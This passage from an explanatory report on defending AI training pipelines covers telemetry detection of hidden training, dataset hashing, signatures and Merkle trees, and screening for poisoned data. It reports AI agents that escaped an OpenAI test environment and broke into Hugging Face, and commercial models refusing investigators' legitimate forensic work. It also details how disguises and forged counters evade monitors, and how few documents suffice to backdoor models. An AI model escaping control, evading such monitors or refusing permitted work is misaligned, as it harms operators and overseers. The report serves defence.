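- the clock speeds of the processor and the memory;
- the traffic to and from the rest of the computer, counted separately in each direction.

None of these measurements reveals the training data or the weights, so a cloud provider could collect them without reading its customers' files. Collecting them doesn't noticeably slow the job either. Tools that profile individual GPU programs give more detail, but Rahman and Tajdari cite one such tool that added 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time.

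The method works because training involves an extra calculation. During inference, a model makes only a *forward pass*, which computes an output from an input. Training adds a *backward pass*, which computes the gradient and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Training therefore uses roughly three times as much energy as inference to process the same amount of text.

Averages alone would not be enough to separate training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 configurations of non-training work and compared how much arithmetic each did per unit of data moved to or from memory. For 101 of them, this ratio fell within the range typical of training. The detector therefore also had to use patterns over time, such as a regular rise and fall in power.

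The team collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, ranging from a laptop to data-centre machines with eight GPUs. Training accounted for 867 of the runs and inference for 352. The other 185 included scientific simulations, video processing, cryptocurrency mining and idle machines. The team disguised 421 of the training runs as something else. Software divided the readings into 30-second windows and computed 166 features for each. A *random forest*, here a set of 400 decision trees that vote on the answer, then labelled each window as training or not.

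| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| All runs together | 98.2% of windows labelled correctly; 98.9% of training windows caught; 3.06% of other windows wrongly flagged |
| A GPU model that the detector had never seen | At least 99% accuracy on each of the nine models |
| Disguised training, with a detector that had seen only ordinary work | From 0% to 100% caught, depending on the disguise |
| A type of disguise new to the detector | 95.2% caught on average |
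| A new type of disguise, designed with knowledge of an earlier version of the detector | 43% or 87% caught on average, for the two types tested |

These results are good evidence that ordinary training leaves a recognisable trace on a single machine. Rahman and Tajdari tested only NVIDIA GPUs and did not test jobs spread over several machines, such as the accounting company's, although they expect the heavy communication between machines to make large runs easier to recognise.

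The detector can distinguish training from other work, but it cannot detect whether the training is malicious. A poisoned dataset goes through the same forward and backward passes as a clean one, so the readings from the coding-assistant job would look much the same with or without the vendor's bad examples. A telemetry alarm is therefore most informative where no training should be running.

On a training cluster, an operator could reverse the test and look for jobs that are labelled as training but behave like something else. That might have exposed the mining programs on hijacked Ray clusters. At the error rate in the study, it would also wrongly flag 1.1% of the windows from genuine training. In *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller*, Benda, Kurshan and Franzon (2026) found that their imitation of a mining program drew 87 watts, while their training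 workload drew 349. But they used one model of GPU, and the "training" was a single matrix multiplication repeated for five minutes. Their result adds little to the 36 mining runs in Rahman and Tajdari's much larger collection.

### Disguised training and forged readings

Someone who controls a job can disguise training as other work, though this usually slows the run. In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised new disguises, measured how many got past the current detector, and retrained it with the new examples. After retraining, the detector caught every disguise it had already seen. A real operator will encounter some new disguises, so the detector's results on unfamiliar ones are a better guide to what it would catch in practice.

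The lowest figure, 43%, was for a small-scale form of fine-tuning disguised by someone who had studied the detector's internals. Rahman and Tajdari treat the theft of the detector as a disaster scenario. They are more confident about large training runs on several GPUs, where the detector caught at least 99.6% of each type of disguise it had not seen before. These results may reassure a regulator looking for the largest models more than a company worried about tampering, because a small fine-tuning run can be enough to add a backdoor.

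All these figures depend on the readings being genuine. The study assumes that a cloud customer trying to hide training controls only the software in the job, not the host's operating system. This assumption may fail if the customer rents a whole physical machine or an intruder gains administrator rights. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) warns that software with enough privileges on the host can reset, forge or suppress the GPU's counters.

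Monfared and colleagues propose sending a GPU small computing tasks at unpredictable times and measuring how long it takes to respond. A GPU busy with other work should respond more slowly, even if its counters show it as idle. However, the tasks use power and processing time. The researchers also present the delays as indications of activity, not proof.

Another option is to measure the electricity from outside. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200 GPU and made five-second recordings of the current, sampling it ten million times a second. From 930 recordings of ordinary work, their detector separated training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, including on language models it had not seen before.

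Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training under four disguises. When the detector had learned from three of the disguises and was tested on the fourth, it caught at least 99% of the training in three of the four cases. In the remaining case it caught 48% to 88%, but adding a second rule, which looks for the brief drop in power when the software updates the weights, raised this to 98% or more. They set the rule's threshold so that it would not relabel any of their ordinary recordings as training. The disguises also slowed the training by 28% to 69%, a serious drawback for an attacker who needed results quickly.

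A customer on rented machines can't install such a probe, though the provider could. Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one physical GPU, so the method would need trials on other machines before anyone could rely on it. It also shares the counters' main limitation, since the current in a power cable does not show what a model is learning.

### Why most alarms can be false

Whether an alarm is worth acting on depends on how rare training is, as well as on the 98.2% accuracy. More than half the runs in Rahman and Tajdari's collection were training, but hidden training should be very rare in a cluster reserved for inference.

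Imagine that such a cluster runs 10,000 jobs in a month, that five of them are hidden training, and that the detector makes one decision per job at the error rates in the study. It will catch about 4.9 of the five, which rounds to all of them. It will also wrongly flag 3.06% of the 9,995 harmless jobs, or about 306. If *r* is the share of jobs that are hidden training, *d* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* its false-positive rate, then

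share of alarms that are real = (*r* × *d*) / (*r* × *d* + (1 − *r*) × *f*)

With *r* = 0.0005, *d* = 0.989 and *f* = 0.0306, only 1.6% of alarms would be real. An analyst who spent half an hour on each of the 311 alarms would need about 155 hours to find five cases. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.05%, roughly one-sixtieth of the measured rate.

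The calculation is simplified, because the study measured errors per 30-second window and a job may last for hours. If errors were random and a single suspicious window were enough to flag a job, about 98% of harmless hour-long jobs, each with 120 windows, would set off an alarm. Flagging a job only when most of its windows look like training would remove nearly all false alarms if errors were random, but they probably aren't, since a harmless program that resembles training in one window is likely to resemble it in the next. Rahman and Tajdari's collection also contains no inference servers handling many users at once, which is what an inference cluster mostly runs, so the false-positive rate on such a cluster could be higher or lower than 3.06%.

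Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) argues that intrusion detection systems in general are limited more by their false-positive rate than by their ability to recognise attacks. The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are real attacks, and the fallacy is to ignore it when judging an alarm. Axelsson considered a system that produces a million audit records a day, of which 20 belong to intrusions. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real.

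*Outside the Closed World* (Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, 2010) gives further reasons why machine learning was rarely used to detect intrusions in practice, despite its success in other fields. Machine learning is good at finding things similar to its training examples, but anomaly detection requires it to recognise new kinds of attack. A false alarm also takes up an analyst's time, and a missed attack can do serious damage. Finally, an anomaly detector can identify unusual activity, but the operator wants to know whether that activity is hostile. The 64-machine job in the table above, for example, could have been started by an intruder or requested by a manager.

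Sommer and Paxson recommended applying machine learning to a narrow task and understanding what the detector has actually learned. Rahman and Tajdari's detector fits that advice fairly well, because it detects one defined activity and learned from examples of both training and other work. Scoring every request for general strangeness would be harder.

### Making alarms worth investigating

The operator can reduce false alarms by requiring a job to fail two checks before it raises an alarm. Suppose the second check catches four in five cases of hidden training, wrongly flags 2% of harmless jobs, and makes errors independently of the telemetry detector. Combining the checks then cuts the 306 false alarms to about six but misses one of the five real cases, so about 40% of alarms are real. The benefit is smaller if the same unfamiliar software causes errors in both checks.

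Rahman and Tajdari found a promising second signal by plugging a desktop computer into a power meter. During ordinary AI and scientific work, the computer drew 68 to 80 watts more than its GPU's power reading showed. For several of the disguises, the difference was 180 to 230 watts, because hiding the training kept the main processor busy, and the GPU's own counters did not show this extra work. They tested only one desktop, and the result would probably be less clear on a data-centre machine running many jobs at once.

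Allow-lists reduce the number of harmless jobs that the detector has to check. If 9,900 of the 10,000 jobs run approved inference software that cannot train a model, only 100 are left for the detector. With all five hidden runs among those 100, it would raise about three false alarms and five real ones. Most of its alarms would then be real, even though the detector itself has not changed. This works only if nobody can alter the approved software or use it to start something else.

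Simple follow-up checks reduce the work of handling the remaining false alarms. A script can look up whether the job has an approved request, which image it used, and whether it wrote a file about the size of a checkpoint. If that resolved 300 of the 311 alarms automatically, an analyst could investigate the other 11 in an afternoon. An operator can also raise the detector's threshold, which reduces false alarms but misses more hidden training. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to prefer a sensitive setting and a cloud provider to prefer one that rarely flags honest customers.

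### How Hugging Face detected the break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that had escaped from an OpenAI test environment broke into part of the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces the entry to a malicious dataset that made one of the platform's processing machines run the attackers' code. People constantly upload datasets for the platform to process, so one more upload was not unusual. The evidence of the attack came mainly from what happened on the machines afterwards.

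Hugging Face's anomaly detectors produced too many alerts for people to read, and it used a large language model to sort the likely threats from the daily noise. The company says it discovered the break-in when the system connected several of these signals. The disclosure gives no false-positive rate, so it is hard to judge how well the system would work elsewhere.

The logs also helped after the alarm. Hugging Face used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, work out the order of the attack and list the credentials involved. It reports that this took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first had refused to help, because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator's questions about attack code from an attacker's. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, which also kept the stolen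 credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises other organisations to have such a model tested and ready before they need it.

However, the detection came late. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) summarises the fuller technical report that the company published on 27 July. The recorded activity began on 9 July, and the security team cut off the agents' network access on 13 July. Several monitoring systems produced signals between those dates, but nobody connected them soon enough, and the alerts did not receive the priority they deserved. Much of the activity took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

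## What do hashes, signatures and provenance records prove about training data?

A job request can come from the right engineer, at the usual hour, for the usual dataset, even if someone replaced part of it the night before. To detect the change, the accounting company has to compare the dataset with a record it made when it approved the data. Cryptographic hashes let it do this with little computation. Signatures and logs make it hard for an intruder to alter the record as well.

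### Hashes and signed lists

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into a 32-byte value. Nobody knows a practical way to produce two files with the same SHA-256 value, so an attacker cannot craft a poisoned dataset that has the same hash as the clean one.

When an engineer approves the dataset, the company computes and stores the dataset's hash. Before each run, the training script hashes the file in the bucket again and compares the two values. If they differ, the file has changed, whether because of an attack, a disk fault or a colleague's forgotten edit.

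Anyone can compute a hash, so if the company keeps the dataset and its hash in the same bucket, an intruder with write access can replace both, and the check will pass. A digital signature prevents this. The engineer's software combines the hash with a private key to produce the signature, and the training script checks it with the matching public key. The intruder cannot sign a new hash without the private key. But the script must get the public key from somewhere the intruder cannot change, or the intruder could replace the key too.

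A single hash of the whole dataset shows only whether the data has changed since the hash was recorded. *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity* (Ali and Cassioli, 2026) points out that a mismatch could mean someone flipped one label or replaced a large part of the file. A signed list of the name and hash of every file in the dataset is more useful, because a mismatch then identifies the changed file, and comparing the names reveals any added or removed files.

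Because hashing takes time, teams may be tempted to check a file only when it arrives and not again before training starts. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, takes up to 26 seconds on a CPU. Their system computes the hashes on the GPU while the data load, up to 180 times faster than their CPU baseline for datasets and 269 times faster for models. It can catch tampering that happens any time before the data reach the GPU's memory, and it works with transfers that bypass the CPU. Gan and Ghodsi assume that the machines doing the signing and checking are secure, but an intruder who controls a worker might turn the check off.

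### Merkle trees

A list of hashes for a billion records would take up 32 gigabytes, and anyone checking one record against the signature would need the whole list. A *Merkle tree* reduces the list to a single 32-byte value. The company hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash, the *root*, is left, and signs only the root.

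Suppose there are eight records and someone wants to prove that record 3 belongs to the signed set. Write *h*₃ for its hash, *h*₁₂ for the hash of the pair *h*₁ and *h*₂, and so on. The prover supplies record 3 and three hashes: *h*₄, *h*₁₂ and *h*₅₆₇₈. The checker then

1. hashes record 3 to get *h*₃;
2. hashes *h*₃ with *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄;
3. hashes *h*₁₂ with *h*₃₄ to get *h*₁₂₃₄;
4. hashes *h*₁₂₃₄ with *h*₅₆₇₈ and compares the result with the signed root.

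If record 3 differs by even one character from the version in the signed set, the final value will not match. Doubling the number of records adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof, so a proof for a set of *n* records needs about log₂ *n* hashes, as *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) explains. For a billion records, that is 30 hashes, because 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof takes up 960 bytes.

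Such a proof could settle a dispute. If the accounting company found an example that taught its coding assistant to insert a security hole, the data vendor might deny supplying it. The company could use a 960-byte proof and the vendor's signature on the root to show that the example was in the set the vendor signed, without disclosing the other records.

A Merkle tree can also help locate a change. An investigator compares the altered dataset's tree with the original, starting at the root and following only the branches that differ. Ali and Cassioli built a version for tables that gives each cell its own hash, tied to its column name and row number, so a report might identify the label in row 412 as changed. They suggest using it after a team has trained on altered data, because two flipped labels might require only a small retraining, while thousands might require a full investigation.

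In Ali and Cassioli's tests, the system detected every change and located single altered values exactly. But inserting or deleting one row made it flag nearly all the later rows, because their row numbers had shifted. Building the tree for a 30-column table also took about 30 times as long as hashing the table row by row. All the test files were under two megabytes. To use the system, an investigator needs either the original tree or an untouched copy of the data to rebuild it from. Ali and Cassioli acknowledge that a signed list of hashes, one per column, would locate a single change equally well. The tree is most useful when that list would be too large to pass around.

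### Append-only logs and provenance records

A signature does not stop the signer from later signing a different version and claiming it was the original. An *append-only log* makes this detectable. Anyone with permission can add an entry, but changing or removing an old one leaves evidence.

*RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes a log of this kind for the certificates that identify websites, and notes that the mechanism would work for any data. The log's entries form a Merkle tree, and the operator signs a new root as the tree grows. To show that no old entry has changed, the operator supplies a *consistency proof*, a short list of hashes from which a checker can compute both an earlier root and the current one. If a log grows from four entries to seven, for example, the proof is a single hash covering entries 5 to 7. The checker hashes the old root together with this hash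 and compares the result with the new root. If the operator had altered any of the first four entries, the values would not match. For a log of a billion entries, the proof needs at most 31 hashes.

A dishonest operator could still keep two versions of the log and show a different one to each customer. Each version would be internally consistent, so the customers would discover the deception only by comparing roots. Laurie and colleagues therefore assume that customers have to trust the operator. Ali and Cassioli avoid relying on an operator by storing roots on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single organisation controls, but each entry incurs a fee. Anyone can also add an entry under any name, so a customer must first learn through another channel which account belongs to the supplier.

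The accounting company could store its provenance records in an append-only log. For each batch of data, an entry might include the web address, the download time, the hash of the file as it arrived, the version of the cleaning script, the hash of the output and the person who approved it. If the company later learned that attackers had controlled one of its source websites in May, it could find every record collected from that site and every model trained on them. The log preserves whatever people enter, including mistakes, so an employee who enters a false source for a file creates a permanent false record with a valid signature.

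### The exact guarantee

A successful check proves that the data are byte-for-byte identical to what the holder of a certain key approved. This holds only if the hash function is sound, the private key is secret and the checking software is intact. The check does not show whether the data were harmless when the key holder approved them.

In the earlier example, a dishonest employee at the data vendor adds 50 examples of insecure code. If the vendor signs the file afterwards, the signature is valid, the download matches its hash, and every later check passes. A company insider whose job includes signing datasets, or an intruder who steals the signing key, can do the same.

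The date of approval matters because a hash can detect tampering only if someone computed it before the tampering. Data from the web often has no such hash.

### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues found two ways an attacker with little money could get material into the large public datasets that developers use for training.

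Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with a caption for each picture. The maintainers do not distribute the pictures because of storage costs, privacy or copyright, so each user downloads them separately. If a website's owner lets its domain name lapse, someone else can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this *split-view poisoning*, because the maintainer and the later user see different content at the same address.

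"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimated that spending $60 a year on expired domains would have given a buyer control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million pictures, or of the larger COYO-700M. For $1,000, the buyer could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M or 0.10% of COYO-700M. New datasets were vulnerable too. COYO-700M had taken nearly a year to collect, and some of its domains had already expired on the day it was released.

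Replacing such a small share of a dataset can be enough to change a model's behavior. In a simulation on their own copy of LAION-400M, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained an image model on it. In 60% of cases, the model misclassified a picture that they had chosen in advance. They also bought a few expired domains from each dataset to monitor requests for the missing pictures. They served no pictures, but counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They searched two datasets for signs that somebody had already carried out this attack and found none.

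Hashes stop split-view poisoning if the maintainer computes them when first collecting the pictures. The new owner of a domain can replace a picture, but the replacement won't match the original hash, so the downloading program discards it. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets began to publish hashes. The team also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the most popular download tool. Publishing hashes isn't enough if download tools don't check them. Two older datasets already had hashes, but nearly all the download scripts people used didn't check them.

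A hash check also rejects harmless changes, so it can discard much of a dataset. A website may recompress its pictures, resize them or upload sharper versions, all of which change the hash. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 download of Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3.3 million pictures, with the files at the same addresses in 2023. About 2.9 million pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62% of what remained.

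Checking pictures against a *perceptual hash*, which stays the same or nearly the same when a picture changes slightly, would keep more of them. But an attacker can design a poisoned picture to have the same perceptual hash as the original, so Carlini and colleagues do not consider it a real defence. A developer who wants both security and a complete dataset needs a stored copy of the original pictures, which the maintainers could not offer.

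The other attack, which Carlini and colleagues call *frontrunning poisoning*, targets sites that anyone can edit. Wikipedia does not allow developers to crawl its live pages and instead publishes a snapshot of the whole encyclopedia twice a month. Editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but the snapshot process visited articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could make a malicious edit shortly before an article was copied. The edit would remain in the snapshot even if an editor removed it from the live page an hour later.

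The researchers estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of the articles in English Wikipedia. They based this on past snapshots and 18 months of editing history, and made no edits themselves. Most of the other language editions they examined were more vulnerable, with a median of 8.2%. The real figures would probably be lower, since Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive users. But the estimate covers only one attempt per article, and an attacker interested in a few articles could keep trying.

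Hashes do not stop frontrunning, because the attacker makes the malicious edits before anyone computes the hash. If Wikipedia publishes a hash of a snapshot containing those edits, every unaltered download will match it. Carlini and colleagues propose defences that give editors more time. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order, so that an attacker would not know when to edit each one. They calculate that this ordering would protect 89.5% of articles from a single edit if the copying took 24 hours and editors needed 2.5 hours on average to find vandalism. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted moderators' corrections before releasing it. In the editing history, editors had undone about half of the bad edits within five minutes and about 90% within a day.

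Both defences depend on an editor recognising the edit as malicious, which is less likely for rarely read articles, languages with few moderators, and changes that look reasonable to a person but affect what a model learns.

The accounting company's own crawl of programming discussions is harder to check because the company has no vetted earlier copy of the pages, and so no approved hash to compare with. Hashing each page as it arrives will reveal later tampering in the bucket, but not earlier tampering. Comparing two crawls doesn't help much either, because honest website owners may rewrite a page completely. Carlini and colleagues suggest that a developer could accept a picture and caption only if they appear together on many different sites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them. For code, this rule would also exclude anything useful that appears in only one project.

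### What the NSA and its partners recommend

The May 2025 guidance from the NSA, CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK draws on this study and adopts most of its defences. In CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, the agency encourages federal bodies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure to follow it. The recommendations that concern integrity checks are:

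- **Hashes.** Dataset maintainers should attach a hash to every item of raw data that they list, and periodically download the items again to look for changes. Users should check the hashes when they download, and discard whatever fails.
- **Signatures.** An organisation should sign the original version of its data, and anyone who revises the data should sign the revision. It should also sign data from outside when they arrive, after checking them as far as possible for malicious material.
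- **Signed databases.** Where feasible, organisations should store training data in an append-only, cryptographically signed database. If someone crops a picture and keeps the result, the new version becomes a separate entry, with a note of what changed.
- **A check before training.** The training system should verify the database's certificate at the start of each run. If the check fails, the team should abort the run and audit the whole database for changes.

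The guidance also calls for quantum-resistant signatures because a large quantum computer could forge the kinds most people use today. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing new research from Anthropic.

The signed revisions would be especially useful to the accounting company. If someone altered the dataset with a stolen storage token, the change would lack a valid signature, and the next training run would stop before reading it. If an employee made the change, the signature would identify the key used. Append-only storage is harder to use because the company may have to delete personal or outdated material, which the agencies accept. Logging only hashes would make deletion easier, since the company could delete a record and keep its hash.

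Besides hashes and signatures, the agencies advise users to consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free of known compromised data. A supplier can certify this only if it has examined the content, and the agencies describe filtering at web scale as a best-effort task and say they cannot yet prescribe methods for it. They suggest that organisations without the resources to check crawled data should not use it until better trust infrastructure exists. Few developers of general-purpose language models could follow that advice, but a company fine-tuning a model for one task might manage with its own code and a few known suppliers.

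### The files between the raw data and the model

A team may check the files it downloads but overlook those its own scripts produce. *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) shows why this matters, using a model that identifies vehicles from about 9,600 sound recordings made at road junctions in Melbourne. Before training, software turns each recording into a *spectrogram*, a picture of its pitches over time. Other files give each recording a label (such as "car" or "truck"), link it to its spectrogram, and assign it to a *split* for training or testing.

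Dahme relabelled 48 trucks as cars, which was enough to make the model mistake nearly all trucks for cars. The sound files did not change, so hashing only the raw recordings would not have revealed the relabelling. In a second experiment, Dahme also added a small bright square to the spectrograms of the relabelled trucks, again without altering the recordings.

The table lists the files that Dahme identifies as exposed when nobody signs them, and what a signature on each could reveal.

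| File | What an attacker could do | What checking a signature would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Mark trucks as cars | Any relabelling after the annotator signed |
| List linking recordings to spectrograms | Pair a recording with the wrong spectrogram or leave it out | Changed, missing or added entries |
| Code that makes the spectrograms | Have it insert a trigger | A modified script, before it runs |
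| Spectrograms | Insert a trigger directly | Edits after the software created the files |
| Splits | Move records so that the tests miss the damage | Any record that changed groups |
| Checkpoint | Replace the weights | A replacement after the run saved the file |

Each signature covers only its own file. Dahme credits hashes of the spectrograms with catching the relabelling as well, but that attack left the spectrograms unchanged, so hashing them alone would miss it. Dahme's proposed Merkle tree solves this problem by binding the pieces together. If *H* is the hash function, the entry for each recording is

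*H*(identifier, label, hash of the sound file, hash of the spectrogram)

Changing a recording's label changes its entry and therefore the root, as does swapping the labels of two recordings. The training program computes the root before it loads any data, and stops if the result differs from the signed value. Entries do not include the split, so the team would have to sign the split file separately.

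Dahme builds this tree only after the software has made the spectrograms. If a dishonest annotation company has already supplied false labels, the tree will preserve them. Each stage therefore also signs its output before the next stage uses it. The signatures shorten the period in which someone can alter a file unnoticed and help show which stage a bad file came from, but they do not correct a label that was false when the annotator signed it.

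The accounting company's cleaning scripts change almost every byte of the vendor's questions and answers, so the vendor's hashes no longer match the cleaned text. Another program then converts that text into *tokens*, the numbered word fragments that a language model reads, and the workers load only the tokens. If the company signs the cleaned text but not the tokens, an intruder can edit the tokens without invalidating the signature.

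Signing the output of every script would let the company detect that edit, unless the intruder controlled the signing machine. To guard against a compromised machine, the company could run the same scripts on the same input on a second machine and compare the hashes of the results. The scripts would have to be *deterministic*, always producing the same output from the same input. Any random choices, such as the order of the records, would therefore need a fixed starting value. A mismatch would then show that one of the machines, or its software, had processed the data differently.

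## Can statistical screening find poisoned data?

Hashes and signatures do not reveal the data vendor's 50 bad examples, so the accounting company has to examine what the examples contain. People cannot read a billion web pages, so developers use *statistical screening*, in which software computes numbers from each example, or from a model trained on the examples, and flags whatever does not fit an expected pattern. Every screen depends on an assumption about how poisoned data differ from clean data.

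| Screen | What it measures | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier test | How far each example is from the others | Poisoned examples look unusual |
| Duplicate check | Identical or nearly identical examples | The attacker repeats the same material |
| Source check | Where examples came from, and whether separate sources agree | The attacker controls few of the sources |
| Comparison with a trusted sample | Differences between new data and data believed to be clean | The sample is clean and covers the same subjects |
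| Spectral signature | Patterns inside a model trained on the data | Poisoned examples form a separate group inside the model |
| Per-class accuracy | Errors on each kind of test case | The poison causes errors without a trigger, and the test data are clean |

### Outliers, duplicates and trusted samples

An outlier test represents each example as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a picture or the counts of different words in a document. It treats these lists as points in space and flags any that lie far from their neighbours or from the average. The NSA recommends running such tests before training. They can catch damaged files, junk and careless poisoning. But they may miss an answer that teaches the coding assistant to insert a security hole, because it may differ from a good answer by a single line. Honest answers about obscure subjects can look much more unusual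 than that.

An attacker can also hide poison among typical examples. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, studied an attack that blends real examples of one class and gives the blends another class's label. The blends lie close together, near the middle of the real examples, so a search for distant points misses them. Gulciftci and Gursoy reversed the test and flagged examples unusually close to their neighbours. On two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles), the reversed test found every poisoned example and flagged no clean ones. But they designed it for this one attack, and a team that doesn't know which attack it faces can't tell whether to look for points that are too far apart or too close together.

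Duplicate checks make it harder to poison a dataset by posting the same text on thousands of sites. Comparing hashes finds exact copies, and fuzzy matching also finds copies with small changes. Neither helps much if the attacker has a language model write thousands of different documents that teach the same thing.

A source check can help find poisoned data that the other screens missed. Suppose an outlier test flags ten of the vendor's examples, and the provenance records show that eight came from the same contributor. The company can then examine everything that person supplied.

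The company could also have its own engineers write 500 questions and answers to compare with the vendor's examples. If 4% of the vendor's database examples leave out a standard safety check and none of the engineers' do, somebody should read the vendor examples that leave it out.

This comparison works only if the trusted sample is clean. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, tested 11 anomaly detectors that learn what is normal from a water-treatment system's sensor readings. They measured performance by F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector. When they added attack records amounting to 1% of the normal data, the score of a detector based on the density of nearby points fell from 0.876 to 0.398. Three other detectors with high initial scores also lost about half or more. An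 isolation forest lost almost nothing even at 10%, but it started at only 0.733. A team that isn't sure its trusted sample is clean may therefore do better with a detector that tolerates contamination, even if it scores lower on clean data.

### Spectral signatures

The outlier tests above work on the examples themselves. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) instead looked at a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing an example. A model trained on backdoored data learns to treat the trigger as strong evidence for the attacker's chosen label, so its activations tend to amplify the trigger's signal, even if the trigger is only one pixel.

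The method has six steps:

1. Train a model on the whole suspect dataset.
2. Take all the examples with one label, run them through the model, and record the activations from a late layer as a list of numbers, *r*ᵢ, for each example *i*.
3. Subtract the average list, *r̄*, from each one.
4. Find the direction *v* in which the resulting lists vary most. In mathematical terms, *v* is the top singular vector of the matrix they form.
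5. Give each example the score ((*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) · *v*)², which is large if the example lies far from the average in that direction.
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, repeat for every other label, and train a new model on what remains.

If the poisoned examples form a distinct group, the difference between that group and the clean examples is likely to dominate *v*, and the poisoned examples will get the highest scores.

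Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per label. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one label. Before screening, the backdoor worked on 74% to nearly 100% of test images with the trigger. In most of the main tests, screening removed every poisoned image. In the worst test, 57 of 250 remained, but after retraining the backdoor worked only 2% of the time. The same calculation on raw pixels did not find the poisoned images.

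The operator must guess the maximum number of poisoned examples, because step 6 removes one and a half times that number from each label. With a guess of 250, the method discards 375 images from each of the ten labels. If the attacker added only 250, at least 3,500 of these 3,750 images are clean. That loss is tolerable in a set of 50,000 images, but a higher guess would discard more.

Tran and colleagues also proved when the method is sure to work. Let *D* be the distance between the average activations of the clean and poisoned groups, *σ*² an upper limit on how much either group varies in any direction, and *ε* the poisoned share of the examples. The method separates the groups if

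*D*² ≥ 6*σ*² / *ε*

The guarantee requires *D* to be at least about 11 times *σ* when 5% of the examples are poisoned, about 77 times when 0.1% are, and about 4,900 times for 250 documents in a billion. The method may still work at smaller distances, but the guarantee is of little use when poisoned examples are very rare.

An attacker can also keep the two groups close together. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the method on poisoned images made to resemble the class they were hidden in. Each test included 100 poisoned images, and the method could flag 135 images. It found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of classes and almost half of them for one pair, even though the researchers had specified which class to search.

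*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the calculation to models of computer code, again one label at a time. The accounting company's assistant writes code instead of classifying it, so its training examples have no such labels. The company could group the examples by task, but ordinary differences within a group might be larger than the effect of the poison.

### How few documents are enough

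In October 2025, a team from the AI developer Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that the number of poisoned documents in the training data matters more than their percentage (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Until recently, researchers usually measured poison as a percentage, which implied that a larger dataset was safer because an attacker had to supply more documents. The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and gave larger models proportionally more text. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions.

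The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It worked in models of every size tested with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. That model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but was not noticeably better protected.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the backdoor needed. The accounting company therefore can't expect to make the vendor's 50 poisoned examples harmless by adding many clean ones.

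This result conflicts with a suggestion in the NSA guidance to add enough clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples so that the model forgets them. Training on clean data after the poisoned data may be more useful. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues gave a model a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, then continued training on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

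The study has important limits. The backdoor made the model produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour, and each poisoned document contained a long stretch of random text that a filter might well notice. The study also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a language model into an assistant.

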